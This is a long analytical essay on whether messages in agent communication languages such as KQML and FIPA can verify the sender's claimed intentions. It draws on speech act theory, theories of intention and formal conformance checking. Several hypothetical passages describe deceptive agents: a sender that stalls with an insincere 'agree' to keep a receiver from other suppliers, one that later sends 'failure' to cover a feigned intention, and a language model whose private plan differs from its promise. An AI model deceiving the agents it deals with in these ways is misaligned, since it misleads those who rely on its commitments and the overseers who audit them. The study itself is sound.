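# Whether messages between AI agents can verify the intentions they claim

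## What it means to verify a stated intention

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with other programs; many current agents run on a language model. Since around 1990, researchers and standards bodies have designed agent communication languages for these exchanges. Each language has a fixed set of message types, such as inform, request and promise, and defines what each type means. Some of the definitions refer to what the sender believes and intends, and critics have long asked how anyone outside the sender could check that.

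Suppose one agent sends another the message "I will deliver the file by noon". A checker, either the receiver or a later auditor, could be testing any of four claims: that this agent sent the message, that it intends to deliver the file, that the file arrives by noon, and that the file arrives because the agent intended to deliver it. A checker can establish one of these claims and learn almost nothing about the others, so any method of verifying agents' promises has to be judged on each claim separately.

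The origin of a message is the easiest part to verify. If the sender signs its messages with a cryptographic key, the receiver can confirm that someone holding that key signed that exact message. Anyone who steals or borrows the key can sign too, so the receiver also needs a reason to think that only this agent had it. Verifying delivery requires the file itself, a timestamp from a clock that both sides trust, and agreement on what the message meant (which file, which time zone's noon, and whether a partial upload counts). No such record can exist before noon. If the file is missing at 12:01, the claim about delivery was false, but the sender may still have intended to deliver it, since a network failure could have stopped an honest sender.

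To verify a stated intention, the checker needs evidence about the sender's state when it sent the message. What counts as evidence depends on what an intention is, and there are several accounts of that.

The claim that the intention caused the action needs the most evidence. A sender might intend to send a file at 11:50, but a routine backup job copies it to the receiver at 11:40, leaving the sender nothing to do. The intention was real and the file arrived on time, but the intention did not cause the file to arrive. In a human example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person who intends to skip breakfast, and skips it because he forgot about it, fulfills his intention without acting intentionally. Even a causal link may not be enough. In another of the entry's examples, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, but the intention makes him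 nervous and he shakes from nerves. Philosophers call this causal deviance and disagree about whether any definition of intentional action can exclude it. Elizabeth Anscombe denied that an intention relates to its execution as an ordinary cause relates to its effect.

With software, a checker could at least remove whatever state encodes the intention, run the agent again under the same conditions, and see whether it still sends the file. An intention that caused the action by a deviant route would also pass this test, so the checker would also want a trace of the steps in between. The test works only if someone can find the state to remove.

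A sender's intention can matter even to a receiver that only wants its file, because the receiver may have to decide whether to wait or pay another supplier before there is a delivery to inspect. Intention also matters after a failure, when an auditor has to choose between repairing a network and excluding a dishonest agent. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis come close to the opposite view in Chopra, Artikis and colleagues' *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), a set of position statements by nine researchers. They quote two biologists who study deceit in animals and who hold that the costs and benefits of a false alarm ought to be the same whether or not the animal can form an intention.

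### Saying as doing

The designers of agent languages took their message types from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin began and John Searle developed. Its central idea is that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering, warning, and naming ships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that "speech act" is a technical term, narrower than "act of speech", which covers any uttering of meaningful words.

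Austin distinguished locutionary, illocutionary and perlocutionary acts, a division that has become more or less canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). In an example from Munindar Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), I can ask you directly to open the window, or I can hint at it. The two wordings are different locutions, but the illocution is the same request. Whether you then open the window is part of the perlocution, the effect on the hearer. In the case of the file, the illocution is a promise, and the perlocution might be that the receiver believes it and turns the other supplier away. The sender does not control that effect. *Social Aspects*, a page in an online survey of agent theories, points out that utterances can fail as physical actions can, since a listener generally controls her own mental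 state. The receiver's belief in the promise is therefore no evidence that the sender is sincere.

One of Searle's conditions for a promise is the sincerity condition, which requires that the speaker intend to do what he promises. A liar violates this condition but still makes a promise. To account for such cases, Searle required only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention, whether or not he has it. A promise can therefore be complete and beyond dispute even if the speaker does not intend to keep it.

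One part of verification, identifying which act a message performs, is easier with agent languages than it is among people. A human listener often has to work out what the speaker meant, since "I will deliver the file by noon" could be a forecast or a promise. An agent's message carries an explicit label for its type, so, as Singh points out, the receiver can tell that it has received a promise without reasoning about the sender's mind. The label doesn't show whether the sender is sincere, because an insincere sender attaches the same one.

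### Three accounts of intention

Most work on software agents starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which the planner fills in as the time for action approaches. For Bratman, an intention differs from a strong desire in that it controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and prompts further reasoning about means. He also holds that a rational planner keeps its intentions consistent with one another and with its beliefs, and intends whatever it believes is necessary to achieve its ends.

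A checker who adopts this account will look at how the sender organises its morning, for example whether it locates the file and turns down a job at 11:30 that would tie up its only connection. Some of this behaviour is visible from outside, but it is weak evidence either way. A sender that does nothing beforehand may still intend to send the file, since sending it may take a second and some plans need no preparation (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of planning to blink at three o'clock tomorrow). And an agent that wants only to look reliable until 11:59 would make the same preparations as an honest one.

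Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a formal theory that accounts for the roles Bratman gives to intention, partly so that it could serve as a specification for artificial agents. Its main building block is the persistent goal, which the same online survey defines on its page *Cohen and Levesque*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if

1. it has the goal that *p* eventually become true, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
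2. before it drops the goal, it comes to believe either that *p* has been achieved or that *p* never will be.

An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing it is about to do the action and then doing it. The belief condition excludes an agent that does the action without realising it.

Under this definition, an agent's later behavior bears on whether it had an intention earlier. If the sender abandons the delivery at ten o'clock because another client pays better, while still believing that the file has not gone out and that it could send it, then it had no persistent goal and did not intend the delivery at nine. If it gave up because it wrongly believed that the file had already arrived, it still meets the definition. A checker can tell these cases apart only by knowing what the agent believed at ten. Cohen and Levesque also allow for intentions that depend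 on a further condition, such as the client still wanting the file, and the checker then has to know that condition as well.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and ascribing to it the beliefs and goals it ought to have. He called this taking the intentional stance. For example, an observer can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, without knowing its code. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has those beliefs and intentions, and the ascription does not also have to match something inside it.

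An outsider can then verify an intention by checking the agent's track record. But a single kept promise is consistent with too many intentions. "It intends to keep its promises" and "it intends to keep its promises while the stakes are low" predict the same behaviour until the stakes rise. Examining the agent's internals may not show which is correct. Singh held that, under the theories of mental concepts current at the time, even someone who knows how an agent is built cannot uniquely determine its beliefs and intentions. Dennett could accept this ambiguity, but it is a bigger problem for an auditor who has to rule on one particular promise.

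The choice of account matters even for a very simple agent, such as a script that announces every morning that it will deliver a file by noon and sends it at 11:50. An observer who takes Dennett's stance can say that the script intends to deliver the file, and will predict the delivery correctly every day, though checking the schedule would work just as well. On Bratman's account the script has no intention, because it does no planning and has nothing to reconsider. Cohen and Levesque's definition can't be applied until someone decides which parts of the script count as beliefs and goals.

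### Mentalist and social semantics

A mentalist semantics defines the meaning of a message by the mental states of the sender and the receiver. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), an early agent language, acquired such a semantics in 1994. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, reproduce its rule for the message type "tell": before telling another agent that something is so, the sender must believe it and must know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. The later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) follows the same approach. Such rules make sincerity part of the language's definition, so an insincere sender breaks the standard. But it is hard to find out whether a given program complies. Vieira and colleagues give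 the example of an old piece of software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML or FIPA messages. Nobody has defined when such a program believes or intends anything, so nobody can prove that its messages meet the rule.

A social semantics defines the meaning of a message by its public effects, chiefly the commitments it creates between agents. In Singh's example, a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind. His formal version also covers intention. When agent *x* promises *p* to agent *y*, it makes two commitments to *y*. The first, C(*x*, *y*, RF*p*), is that *p* will eventually hold in the course that events really take. The second, C(*x*, *y*, *x*IF*p*), is that *x* intends *p* to come about. These correspond to the claims about delivery and intention. In a third commitment, *x* vouches to the surrounding group that what it promises will happen. This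 ties the delivery to the promise rather than to the intention, so none of the three covers the claim about cause. Singh finds the commitment to an intention harder to check than the commitment to a fact, which one can test by challenging the fact. Testing a commitment to an intention requires inferring the intention from the agent's other messages and actions. He considers this too unreliable for open systems, where the agents come from different designers and serve different interests.

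### What the checker can see

The checkers in these arguments do not all have the same access. A receiver in an open market sees only messages and actions. It can record who promised what and whether each promise was kept. It may occasionally catch an agent contradicting itself, which is evidence of insincerity, but Singh thinks that in general agents in open environments cannot safely tell whether another is sincere. In Chopra and colleagues, the nine contributors agreed that the semantics of communication in open systems must rest on social concepts, though this is less surprising given that several of them had built such systems. One, Jamal Bentahar, still saw a role for beliefs and intentions in explaining how agents decide what to say. Another, Frank Dignum, objected that commitments alone give an observer no information about how an agent will behave. Amit Chopra replied that commitments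 are meant to create expectations, not predict behavior, and that an agent that fails to meet an expectation is out of compliance. That answer lets an auditor judge an agent once a deadline has passed, but it gives a receiver little help in judging beforehand whether the agent will keep its promise.

Other checkers can read the program, and how much they learn from it depends on the language it is written in. AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents, has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and earlier work had defined precisely what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to intend something. Vieira and colleagues could therefore state exactly how a message changes the receiving agent's beliefs and intentions. For the same reason, someone with access to a sender written in AgentSpeak can look for the intention to deliver the file in the state of the running program. Vieira and colleagues concede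 that the method is formally limited to AgentSpeak agents. It avoids Singh's doubt about reading intentions off an agent's construction because the definition stipulates which structures are the intentions, so a checker who rejects that stipulation still faces the doubt.

Reading the code helps much less with an agent that runs on a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. A checker may instead have access to the model's private text or its internal activity. The private text can include a plan that the other agents never see, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. If the sender's private plan reads "promise noon, send nothing", that is better evidence of its intention than the promise is, because the model did not write the plan for the receiver. However, the plan may not match what drives the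 action. The internal activity, meaning the numbers that the network computes as it runs, is closer to the cause of the action, but the checker has to show that a pattern in it represents the intention to deliver the file and not just the topic of files.

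## A FIPA message that says the sender intends to act

KQML and the FIPA standard were designed for agents that did not run on language models. These older agents were programs with a knowledge base and sometimes a planner, often built from ordinary code. Whoever built such a program could at least try to say what it believed and intended, and both languages relied on this. Each has a message type for announcing what the sender is going to do, and defines that type by an intention of the sender.

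### An advertised intention in KQML

Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, described KQML message types by conditions on the sender and receiver. Preconditions state what must be true of the sender before it sends a message and of the receiver before it can process one. Postconditions state what is true of each afterwards. A completion condition describes the final state, after any conversation started by the message has ended. All these conditions use the vocabulary of belief, knowledge, desire and intention.

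Vieira and colleagues reproduce the sender's precondition for "tell." Once A has told B that X, B knows that A believes X (written Know(B, Bel(A, X))), and A knows that B knows this. No condition requires B to believe X.

Labrou and Finin use "know" in a weaker sense than ordinary English, where nobody can know a falsehood. In their framework, an agent can know about another agent's state if a message has communicated that state to it, and they add no rule that the state must be real. After an insincere "tell", B therefore "knows" that A believes X even though A does not, so this knowledge does not verify A's sincerity as it would in the ordinary sense. Labrou and Finin expect a reply of "error" or "sorry" when the preconditions fail, but B can detect only a failure of its own preconditions because it cannot check A's.

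In KQML, an agent states an intention with the message "advertise". Agent A uses it to tell agent B that A can and will process a certain message M if B sends it. The precondition is Int(A, Proc(A, M)), meaning that A intends to process M, and the postcondition for B is that B knows of this intention. Labrou and Finin class the act as a commissive, a speech act that commits the speaker to a course of action. Other messages depend on it. For example, before A may ask B whether something is true, A must know that B intends to process the question, which A normally learns from an earlier advertisement by B.

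An agent can carry out an advertised intention by doing very little. Proc(A, M) means that A passes message M to the code its programmer assigned to such messages, which Labrou and Finin state does not guarantee proper processing. A may even reply "sorry", meaning that it processed M but has no response to give, either because it could not find one or because it did not want to give one. A service that advertises itself and then answers every question with "sorry" has therefore done what it announced. The completion condition of "advertise" is even weaker, since it holds as soon as B knows of the intention, before A has processed anything. Labrou and Finin describe the commitment in prose, but their formal conditions include no obligation that an auditor could later find unmet.

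They also adopted no particular theory of desire or intention, and meant the mental terms only as a way of viewing an agent. They offered a test for belief but not for intention. Bel(A, P) means that P is true for A or that A can prove it, so anyone who can query A's knowledge base can check whether A believes P, though what counts as a proof depends on the system.

### How FIPA defines "agree"

In December 2002, FIPA, a non-profit association, issued its library of 22 communicative acts as a standard. An agent uses one of these acts, "agree", to accept a request to do something (FIPA 2002). In FIPA's example, one agent asks another to deliver a box to a certain location, and the other agrees but adds that the order has low priority.

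The message has two parts, an action and a condition φ. The condition can tell the receiver when the sender will act, so for the delivery of a file by noon it might be that noon has not yet come. FIPA gives "agree" no meaning of its own beyond these parts. When agent *i* agrees with agent *j* to do something, the message is shorthand for an "inform" message about *i*'s intention:

⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, α)⟩

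α = Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ)

Done(a, φ) means that action *a* has just taken place and that φ was true just before it. Iᵢ means that *i* has the intention to bring something about. So α is the proposition that *i* intends to do the act, at a time when φ holds. FIPA then attaches two formulas to the message:

Feasibility precondition: Bᵢα ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼα ∨ Uifⱼα)

Rational effect: Bⱼα

The feasibility precondition must hold for the sender to perform the act. Bᵢα, the sincerity condition, requires that *i* believe that it has the intention. The rest requires that *i* not already believe that *j* has a view on the matter, whether *j* believes α or its negation (Bifⱼα) or is unsure but finds one of the two more likely (Uifⱼα). The rational effect is the result an agent would send the message to achieve, namely that *j* comes to believe that *i* intends the act. FIPA warns senders that they cannot assume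 this result will follow.

Neither formula mentions the delivery. According to Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, an agent conforms to FIPA's language if the precondition holds for it when it sends the message, whether or not the rational effect follows. An agent that agreed in good faith and then lost the file has complied with the definition of "agree", and so has one that never delivers because something else always has a higher priority. An agent that delivered on time but did not intend to when it agreed has violated the definition. FIPA's "agree" requires the intention but not the responsibility for having it, which Searle made part of a promise. The message is therefore a report of the sender's intention, true or false when sent, and creates no obligation to deliver.

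The definition of intention also does not bind the sender for long. FIPA follows Cohen and Levesque in treating an intention as a persistent goal, which an agent may drop once it believes the goal is unachievable. An overly pessimistic program could sincerely agree to every request and conclude five minutes later that it can fulfill none of them.

An agent sends "failure" to tell another agent that it attempted an action and did not complete it. Formally, the sender asserts that it attempted the action, that just before the attempt the action was feasible and the sender intended it, that the action remains undone, and that the sender no longer intends it. The sender also gives a reason, but FIPA notes that its formula does not express that this reason caused the failure; the causal link is only an informal implication. In FIPA's example, a program tried to open a file named "foo.txt" and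 found no such file. A checker could confirm that the file was missing, but the claim that the program intended to open it is still the sender's report about itself. An agent that never meant to act can therefore send "agree" and later "failure", using the second message to support the intention it claimed in the first.

### From the message to the intention

FIPA's rules do let the receiver conclude that the sender intends to act. Suppose that *i* sends *j* an "agree" about the file.

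1. *j* observes the message and so believes that *i* has performed the act: Bⱼ Done(a), where *a* is the act of agreeing.
2. FIPA's Property 5, applied to *j*, is Bⱼ(Done(a) → FP(a)), where FP(a) stands for the feasibility precondition. An observer believes that if someone has performed an act, its precondition holds. From this and step 1 it follows that BⱼBᵢα: *j* believes that *i* believes that it intends to deliver the file.
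3. In FIPA's logic, agents are always right about their own attitudes. If ψ describes an attitude of *i*, then ψ and Bᵢψ are equivalent. Since α describes an intention of *i*, and *j* reasons by the same logic, *j* can replace Bᵢα with α. The result is Bⱼα: *j* believes that *i* intends to deliver the file.

This is the rational effect of "agree". FIPA limits Property 5 to preconditions that persist after the act. The part of the precondition about *j*'s views probably does not persist, because once *i* has sent the message, it will probably expect *j* to have a view. But the derivation needs only the sincerity condition to persist, and it normally would, because FIPA's intentions are persistent goals.

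The same steps give a weaker result for an ordinary "inform", such as the message that it is raining. Steps 1 and 2 show that *j* believes that *i* believes that it is raining. Step 3 does not apply, because rain is not an attitude of *i*. Under FIPA, whether *j* also comes to believe that it is raining depends on how far *j* trusts *i*'s sincerity and reliability. With "agree", the logic leads *j* to believe in the intention without the judgement of trust that FIPA's prose assigns to the receiver. Property 5 already supplies the sincerity, and reliability is not in question because *i* cannot be mistaken about its own intention.

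Labrou and colleagues approximate KQML's "tell" in FIPA's terms as an "inform" whose content is that the sender believes φ, so "tell" is also a report on the sender's own mind.

The derivation is valid, but an auditor cannot use it to verify the intention. Property 5 amounts to the assumption that the sender conforms to the standard. To find out whether *i* conformed when it sent "agree", an auditor has to find out whether Bᵢα was true, but the derivation yields Bᵢα only because step 2 assumes that *i* conformed. Suppose one sender will deliver the file and another is stalling to keep the receiver from going to another supplier. Both send the same message, so the receiver follows the same three steps and reaches the same conclusion about each, which is false for the sender that is stalling. FIPA's logic allows this because Property 5 describes what observers believe, and the logic of belief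 that FIPA uses (KD45) requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not to be true.

Even if Property 5 is true by definition, the receiver still needs a premise about the sender's mind that the message cannot supply. Parts of the standard do support reading it as a definition. The annex on the formal model allows an agent to inform another of *p* only if it believes *p*, and it classes this belief among the "ability preconditions" of the act. On that reading, a liar does not perform a false "inform" but only transmits characters that look like one, and every genuine "agree" comes with the intention. Step 1 then becomes doubtful, because *j* has seen only the characters and cannot know that an "agree" has taken place until it knows that *i* has the intention. Singh raised this problem in 1998, when he asked whether an agent that reports rain without believing it is raining has performed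 an "inform", and found that the mentalist approaches had no clear answer.

FIPA's Property 4 supports a different inference. When an agent observes a communicative act, it should believe that the sender intends the act's rational effect:

Bⱼ(Done(a) ∧ Agent(i, a) → Iᵢ RE(a))

Applied to "agree", Property 4 means that *j* believes that *i* intends *j* to believe that *i* intends to deliver. FIPA adds a stricter version, in which the sender intends to make that purpose public. Property 4 is a safer assumption about strangers than Property 5, because even a stalling sender wants the receiver to believe that it intends to deliver. An honest sender wants the same thing, so Property 4 cannot help the receiver tell the two apart.

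FIPA was aware of some of this. In a footnote to "confirm", an act closely related to "inform", it concedes that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it places such cases outside the specification's scope. Michael Wooldridge had set out the requirements for verifiable semantics in 1998, but FIPA says in the annex that it has not solved conformance testing, which means showing unambiguously that a program is correct with respect to the formal model. In the same annex, it still requires agents that claim to conform to behave in accordance with the annex's definitions.

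The standard assumes much less about agents' cooperation than about their honesty. In one example, Harry asks Sally whether it is raining, and FIPA notes that he cannot assume she will tell him, since she is independent and may be busy elsewhere. Under "cancel", it adds that an agent is free to ignore a request to stop what it is doing. But if Sally does answer, under Property 5 Harry believes that she means what she tells him.

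### Looking for the intention in ordinary code

An auditor with access to the sender's program could try to look for the intention directly instead of deriving it, but FIPA does not specify where in the program it should be. The annex uses its mental model to ground the meaning of messages, and explicitly states that the model is not an architecture for agents. A goal or an intention can be an explicit term in an agent built around beliefs, desires and intentions (a BDI agent), or it can lie "implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java or database agent.

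This makes the standard usable by many more programs, but it also makes a violation much harder to identify. A small file server in Java might send "agree" when a request arrives, then add a job to a queue. Another part of the program later takes the job from the queue and sends the file. The queue entry does not exist yet when the message goes out, so it cannot be the intention at that moment. One could reasonably place the intention in the next line of code, which the program will reach unless it crashes. But the queue might silently discard jobs when the server is busy, and the programmer might have assumed that the server would never be busy. If a programmer's assumptions can count as the program's intention, this server intends to deliver every file it agrees to deliver, including those whose jobs it discards.

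The sincerity condition requires the server to believe that it intends the delivery. Under FIPA's logic, that belief is equivalent to the intention, so an auditor has nothing further to look for. If the auditor decides that the queue entry is the intention, it follows that the server believes it has that intention.

Singh's 1998 objection concerns this problem. He imagined an agent, Avi, telling another, Bob, that it is raining, and asked how anyone could establish that Avi had complied with the semantics, which require Avi to believe that it is raining. Checking whether a data structure named "beliefs" contains the string "raining" would exclude most practical agents, which have no such structure. Two agents could also have identical structures but act so differently, because of other parts of their code, that one could not be sure they had the same beliefs. But if the test does not require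 an explicit representation, anyone can claim anything about what Avi believes.

He concluded that compliance under such a semantics depends only on how the designer has documented the agent, not on what the agent does or how it works. A designer could satisfy the standard by writing in a code comment that the program is correct. Singh considered this position incoherent, which was one of his reasons for preferring a social semantics.

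The argument about belief also applies to intention. The server's programmer can document the queue entry as an intention, and no test of the code will contradict the comment. But code can sometimes be evidence, and Singh's conclusion is too strong if it means otherwise. Suppose that Avi reads a rain sensor, uses the reading to close the windows, and reports rain only when the sensor does. Most engineers would readily say that this program believes it is raining, and that a program sending weather reports at random does not. Similarly, if a server agrees to deliver files but contains no code that could ever send one, it is hard to see what in it could count as an intention to deliver, however it is documented. Reading the program can therefore sometimes refute an "agree". Singh's argument does rule out a criterion that works for every design, which an open standard needs because its agents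 come from many builders who do not share their code or their conventions.

Singh also gave an example in which Avi promises Bob that it will rain, and complained that the existing approaches ignored whether Avi could make it rain. The precondition of FIPA's "agree" likewise does not require the sender to be able to do what it agrees to do. The sender must intend to do it, and under FIPA's definition an agent loses an intention when it comes to believe that the goal is unachievable. A program that has never considered whether the goal is achievable can therefore sincerely agree to do something impossible.

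Labrou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the experience of people who built such systems. The logics behind the two languages were often impossible to compute or had no efficient implementation, so a program written to follow them would differ from the theory substantially and probably unpredictably. If the program had no beliefs or intentions in the theory's sense, its programmer would most likely rely on an intuitive understanding of the message types, which might prevail over the formal definitions. One programmer might have an agent send "agree" as soon as a request parses correctly, and another only after the agent has reserved time for the job. Both would think they had implemented the standard, but a receiver could rely on the second agent far more than on the first.

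Labrou and colleagues also reported that, as of spring 1998, they knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language. KQML had users, though its implementations generally could not exchange messages with one another. Although two of them had written KQML's formal semantics, the three judged the dispute over semantics to be much less important in practice than it sounded, as long as nobody could define or identify conformance. They also acknowledged that a satisfactory solution might be impossible.

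### Prices, reminders and bargaining

Another of Singh's examples concerns the part of the precondition about the receiver. Avi and Bob have settled on a price, and Avi wants to close the negotiation by stating that it is 5 dollars. Avi knows that Bob already believes this. Singh took the example from Arcol, a language that France Télécom developed and on which FIPA based its own. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes that the other does not already believe it, so Avi cannot send the message.

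FIPA's 2002 definition is somewhat less strict. Avi need not establish what Bob believes, as long as it doesn't already believe that Bob has a view. Avi still fails this condition, because it has just settled the price with Bob. Nor can it use the related acts, since "confirm" requires Avi to believe that Bob is uncertain about the price, and "disconfirm" is for telling Bob that something is false. Avi can close the deal with "accept-proposal", which informs Bob that Avi intends him to go ahead on the stated terms. Bob may not already know of that intention, so the message is permissible, but only once, and Avi still has no way to read back the price. People repeat agreed terms partly to leave a record that both sides had the same number in mind, and an auditor would especially want to find such a record.

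The rule has the same effect on "agree". A sender that agreed at nine to deliver the file, and believes that the receiver believed it, cannot send the same message at eleven as reassurance. The receiver cannot send a reminder either. FIPA permits a "request" only if the requester believes that the other agent does not already have the action as a persistent goal, and an agent that has accepted an unconditional "agree" believes that the other agent does. To enforce these preconditions, an auditor would need evidence of what one agent believed about another agent's beliefs. It seems unlikely that anyone would try. Programmers will have their agents send the reminder anyway, and then a receiver can no longer infer from a message that all of its preconditions hold.

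Commerce poses a more serious problem. Arcol's agents had to be sincere and could assume that others were too, so Singh argued that nobody could use the language where sincerity was in doubt, as in electronic commerce or any negotiation. The assumption suited Arcol's original application, a user interface in which the program dealt with a single user. In a market, a buyer who reasons by Property 5 will believe every seller.

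FIPA's own examples nonetheless include trade, such as an agent inviting proposals for the sale of fifty boxes of plums at a price below 10. In a note for future extension under "accept-proposal", FIPA admits that bargaining does not fit its formulas well, because negotiating parties "may not unequivocally intend their opening bids" and may be prepared to accept another price. The formula makes the price part of the intention, so an agent that bids 8 must intend a sale at 8. It does not describe an agent that bids 8 but would gladly accept 9, though that agent is not lying in any ordinary sense.

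### What the mental definitions are good for

FIPA does not appear to have published a direct reply to Singh. A defence can start from what the definitions let a builder do. Suppose an agent has a planner that follows FIPA's rules, and it wants a customer to stop looking for other suppliers. It therefore wants the customer to believe that it intends to deliver. By Property 1, an agent that intends a result comes to intend one of the acts it knows that have this result as their rational effect, unless it has a reason against them. "Agree" is such an act. By Property 2, an agent that intends an act must either believe that the act is feasible or intend to reach that belief. If the agent does not intend to deliver, "agree" is not feasible, and the planner must either adopt that intention or find another way to influence the customer.

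An agent with such a planner would send an insincere "agree" only if its code contained a mistake. The mental definitions are useful to the planner, which chooses a message for its rational effect and sends it only if the precondition holds. Labrou and colleagues had doubts about conformance, but they found theories of belief, desire and intention an appealing framework for this kind of work, because communicating agents convey such states or try to alter them in others.

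If the same builder also controls the receiver, Property 5 becomes a reasonable rule to give it. The builder knows how the senders decide what to send, so the receiver can skip checking their sincerity. The evidence for the intention comes from the builder's knowledge of the senders' code, and the message only reports that the code has reached a certain state. If the system later admits an agent from elsewhere, or an intruder takes over a sender, the receiver will keep drawing the same conclusions even though the builder's knowledge no longer justifies them.

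In *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (1999), Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani argued that there are fundamental limits to using mental attitudes as a semantics for messages. They defined meaning by protocols instead and gave attitudes a smaller role, which was to link what an agent "thinks" about a message's content to what it does in response. They separated normative specifications, which bind every agent, from informative ones, which offer guidance, and demonstrated the scheme with two BDI agents.

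Under this division, the binding part of a standard might require that an "agree" answer an earlier request and that a report of success or failure follow. An auditor could detect violations from a log alone. FIPA's messages already include some of the necessary information, since in the example of the box the "agree" quotes the reference number of the request it answers. The intention to deliver would move to the guidance, as advice on when an agent should send the message. The receiver would still have no new evidence of what the sender intends.

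A year later, in *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, Pitt and Mamdani (2000) applied the idea to sincerity. They argued that the sincerity condition is a useful guideline for agents that cooperate but should not be part of the normative semantics of an agent language. They distinguished a message's meaning in isolation from its meaning in a particular conversation or application. The same "agree" could then carry a duty of sincerity among the programs that schedule a hospital's operating theatres, but not in a bargaining game. This seems to suit FIPA's range of uses better than one rule for all of them. It also leaves the people who run each application to find out when an agent has broken the duty and decide what to do about it.

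*A formal framework for the semantics of agent interactions* (2005) is a later repair that keeps beliefs and intentions in the definitions. It gives them explicit axioms, treats sincerity and trustworthiness as social attitudes with their own axioms, and proposes simpler definitions for many of FIPA's acts. Stating sincerity separately is an improvement because readers can see which conclusions depend on it, but the axiom does not help anyone find out which agents satisfy it. As a test case, the framework specifies the contract net protocol, in which a manager invites bids for a task and awards it to a contractor. The framework can be used to prove that the protocol always terminates, but an exchange can terminate even if the contractor does not intend to do the work.

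## Checking an agent's program against the meaning of its messages

Because an agent's mental states are hidden, Singh defined messages by their public effects. Michael Wooldridge, another computer scientist, tried to keep definitions that refer to the sender's internal state. He replaced belief and intention with a kind of knowledge that a checker can ascribe to any program by reading its code.

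### The conformance problem

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines the observer's task as deciding whether a given program respects a communication language's semantics whenever it sends a message in that language.

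Checking that messages have the right form is trivial. To check their meaning, Wooldridge notes that the rules of an agent language generally constrain the sender, so a checker can treat each rule as a specification for the sender's program. If "inform" requires the sender to believe the content, the checker has to prove that the program never sends an "inform" without believing its content. Engineers routinely prove similar things about programs, such as that one never divides by zero, but those proofs depend on knowing what it means for a variable to be zero. Nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program.

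A second obstacle is the difficulty of the logic. According to an unsigned online summary of Wooldridge's 1998 paper, he showed that conformance is undecidable for FIPA's logic, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. According to the same summary, he also built two simpler frameworks, one on ordinary propositional logic and one on a propositional logic of knowledge grounded in program states, and showed that checking conformance in them is co-NP-complete.

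These results fit well-known facts about logic. FIPA's language includes first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide which first-order formulas are valid. In propositional logic, a check always ends with an answer, but it may take too long to be useful. Suppose that a sender's state is a list of propositional formulas, and that the sender may send "inform" only if the list entails the message's content. A single assignment of true and false that makes the whole list true and the content false proves a violation, and anyone can check such an assignment quickly. To prove that none exists, a checker can try all 2ⁿ assignments for *n* basic propositions, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

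### Knowledge without a database of beliefs

Wooldridge's 1999 language, which he offered as a proof of concept and not as a rival standard, has four message types. In each, α is an action and φ is a formula:

- inform(φ): the sender must know φ.
- ask-whether(φ): the sender must know neither φ nor its negation.
- commit(α, φ): the sender must know that it will do α before φ becomes true.
- refrain(α, φ): the sender must know that it will not do α until φ becomes true.

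He included "commit" and "refrain" because he thought neither the original KQML nor FIPA's language had a message type that commits the sender to a course of action.

Wooldridge uses "know" in a technical sense taken from earlier work on distributed systems. A program's local state at any moment is its place in the code and the values of its variables. The global state combines the local states of all the programs. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state in which the program's local state is the same as it is now. A file server whose variable *x* is 5 knows that *x* is 5. It usually doesn't know which line the client's program has reached, but it might if the server is at a line it can reach only after the client has sent a request.

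The fact does not have to appear anywhere in the program, because the checker does all the reasoning. This avoids Singh's dilemma about the string "raining", because the test needs no data structure named "beliefs" and does not depend on the programmer's comments. The definition also makes knowledge stricter than belief. Whatever a program knows is true, because the present state is always one of the states that the program cannot tell apart from the present one. A weather agent with a broken sensor that reports rain on a dry day violates the rule for "inform", even if it has no reason to doubt the sensor. Under FIPA, it would conform because it believes what it reports.

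The rule for "commit" from agent *i* to agent *j* is

doᵢ(commitᵢⱼ(α, φ)) ⇒ Kᵢ ¬((¬doᵢ(α)) W φ)

Kᵢ means "*i* knows that", and doᵢ(α) means that *i* now does α. The formula *p* W *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does. So (¬doᵢ(α)) W φ means that *i* does not do α before φ becomes true, and with the negation sign in front, the formula means that *i* does.

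Wooldridge comments that under this rule φ might never become true, and *i* might therefore never do α. The formula as printed rules this out, because the negation excludes any future in which ¬doᵢ(α) holds forever. Replacing W with U, a stronger "until" that requires *q* to become true eventually, would make the formula match the comment. The choice makes no difference for a deadline such as noon, which is bound to arrive.

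### A program that commits

Wooldridge's own example is an eight-line program that uses "inform" and "refrain". It sets *x* to 5, promises not to announce that *x* > 6 until *x* = 7, adds 1 to *x* until it exceeds 6, and then makes the announcement. He states that the program conforms and sketches how the proof would go. A shorter program can show how "commit" works:

```
1: commit(deliver, x = 2)
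2: x := x + 1
3: deliver
4: x := x + 1
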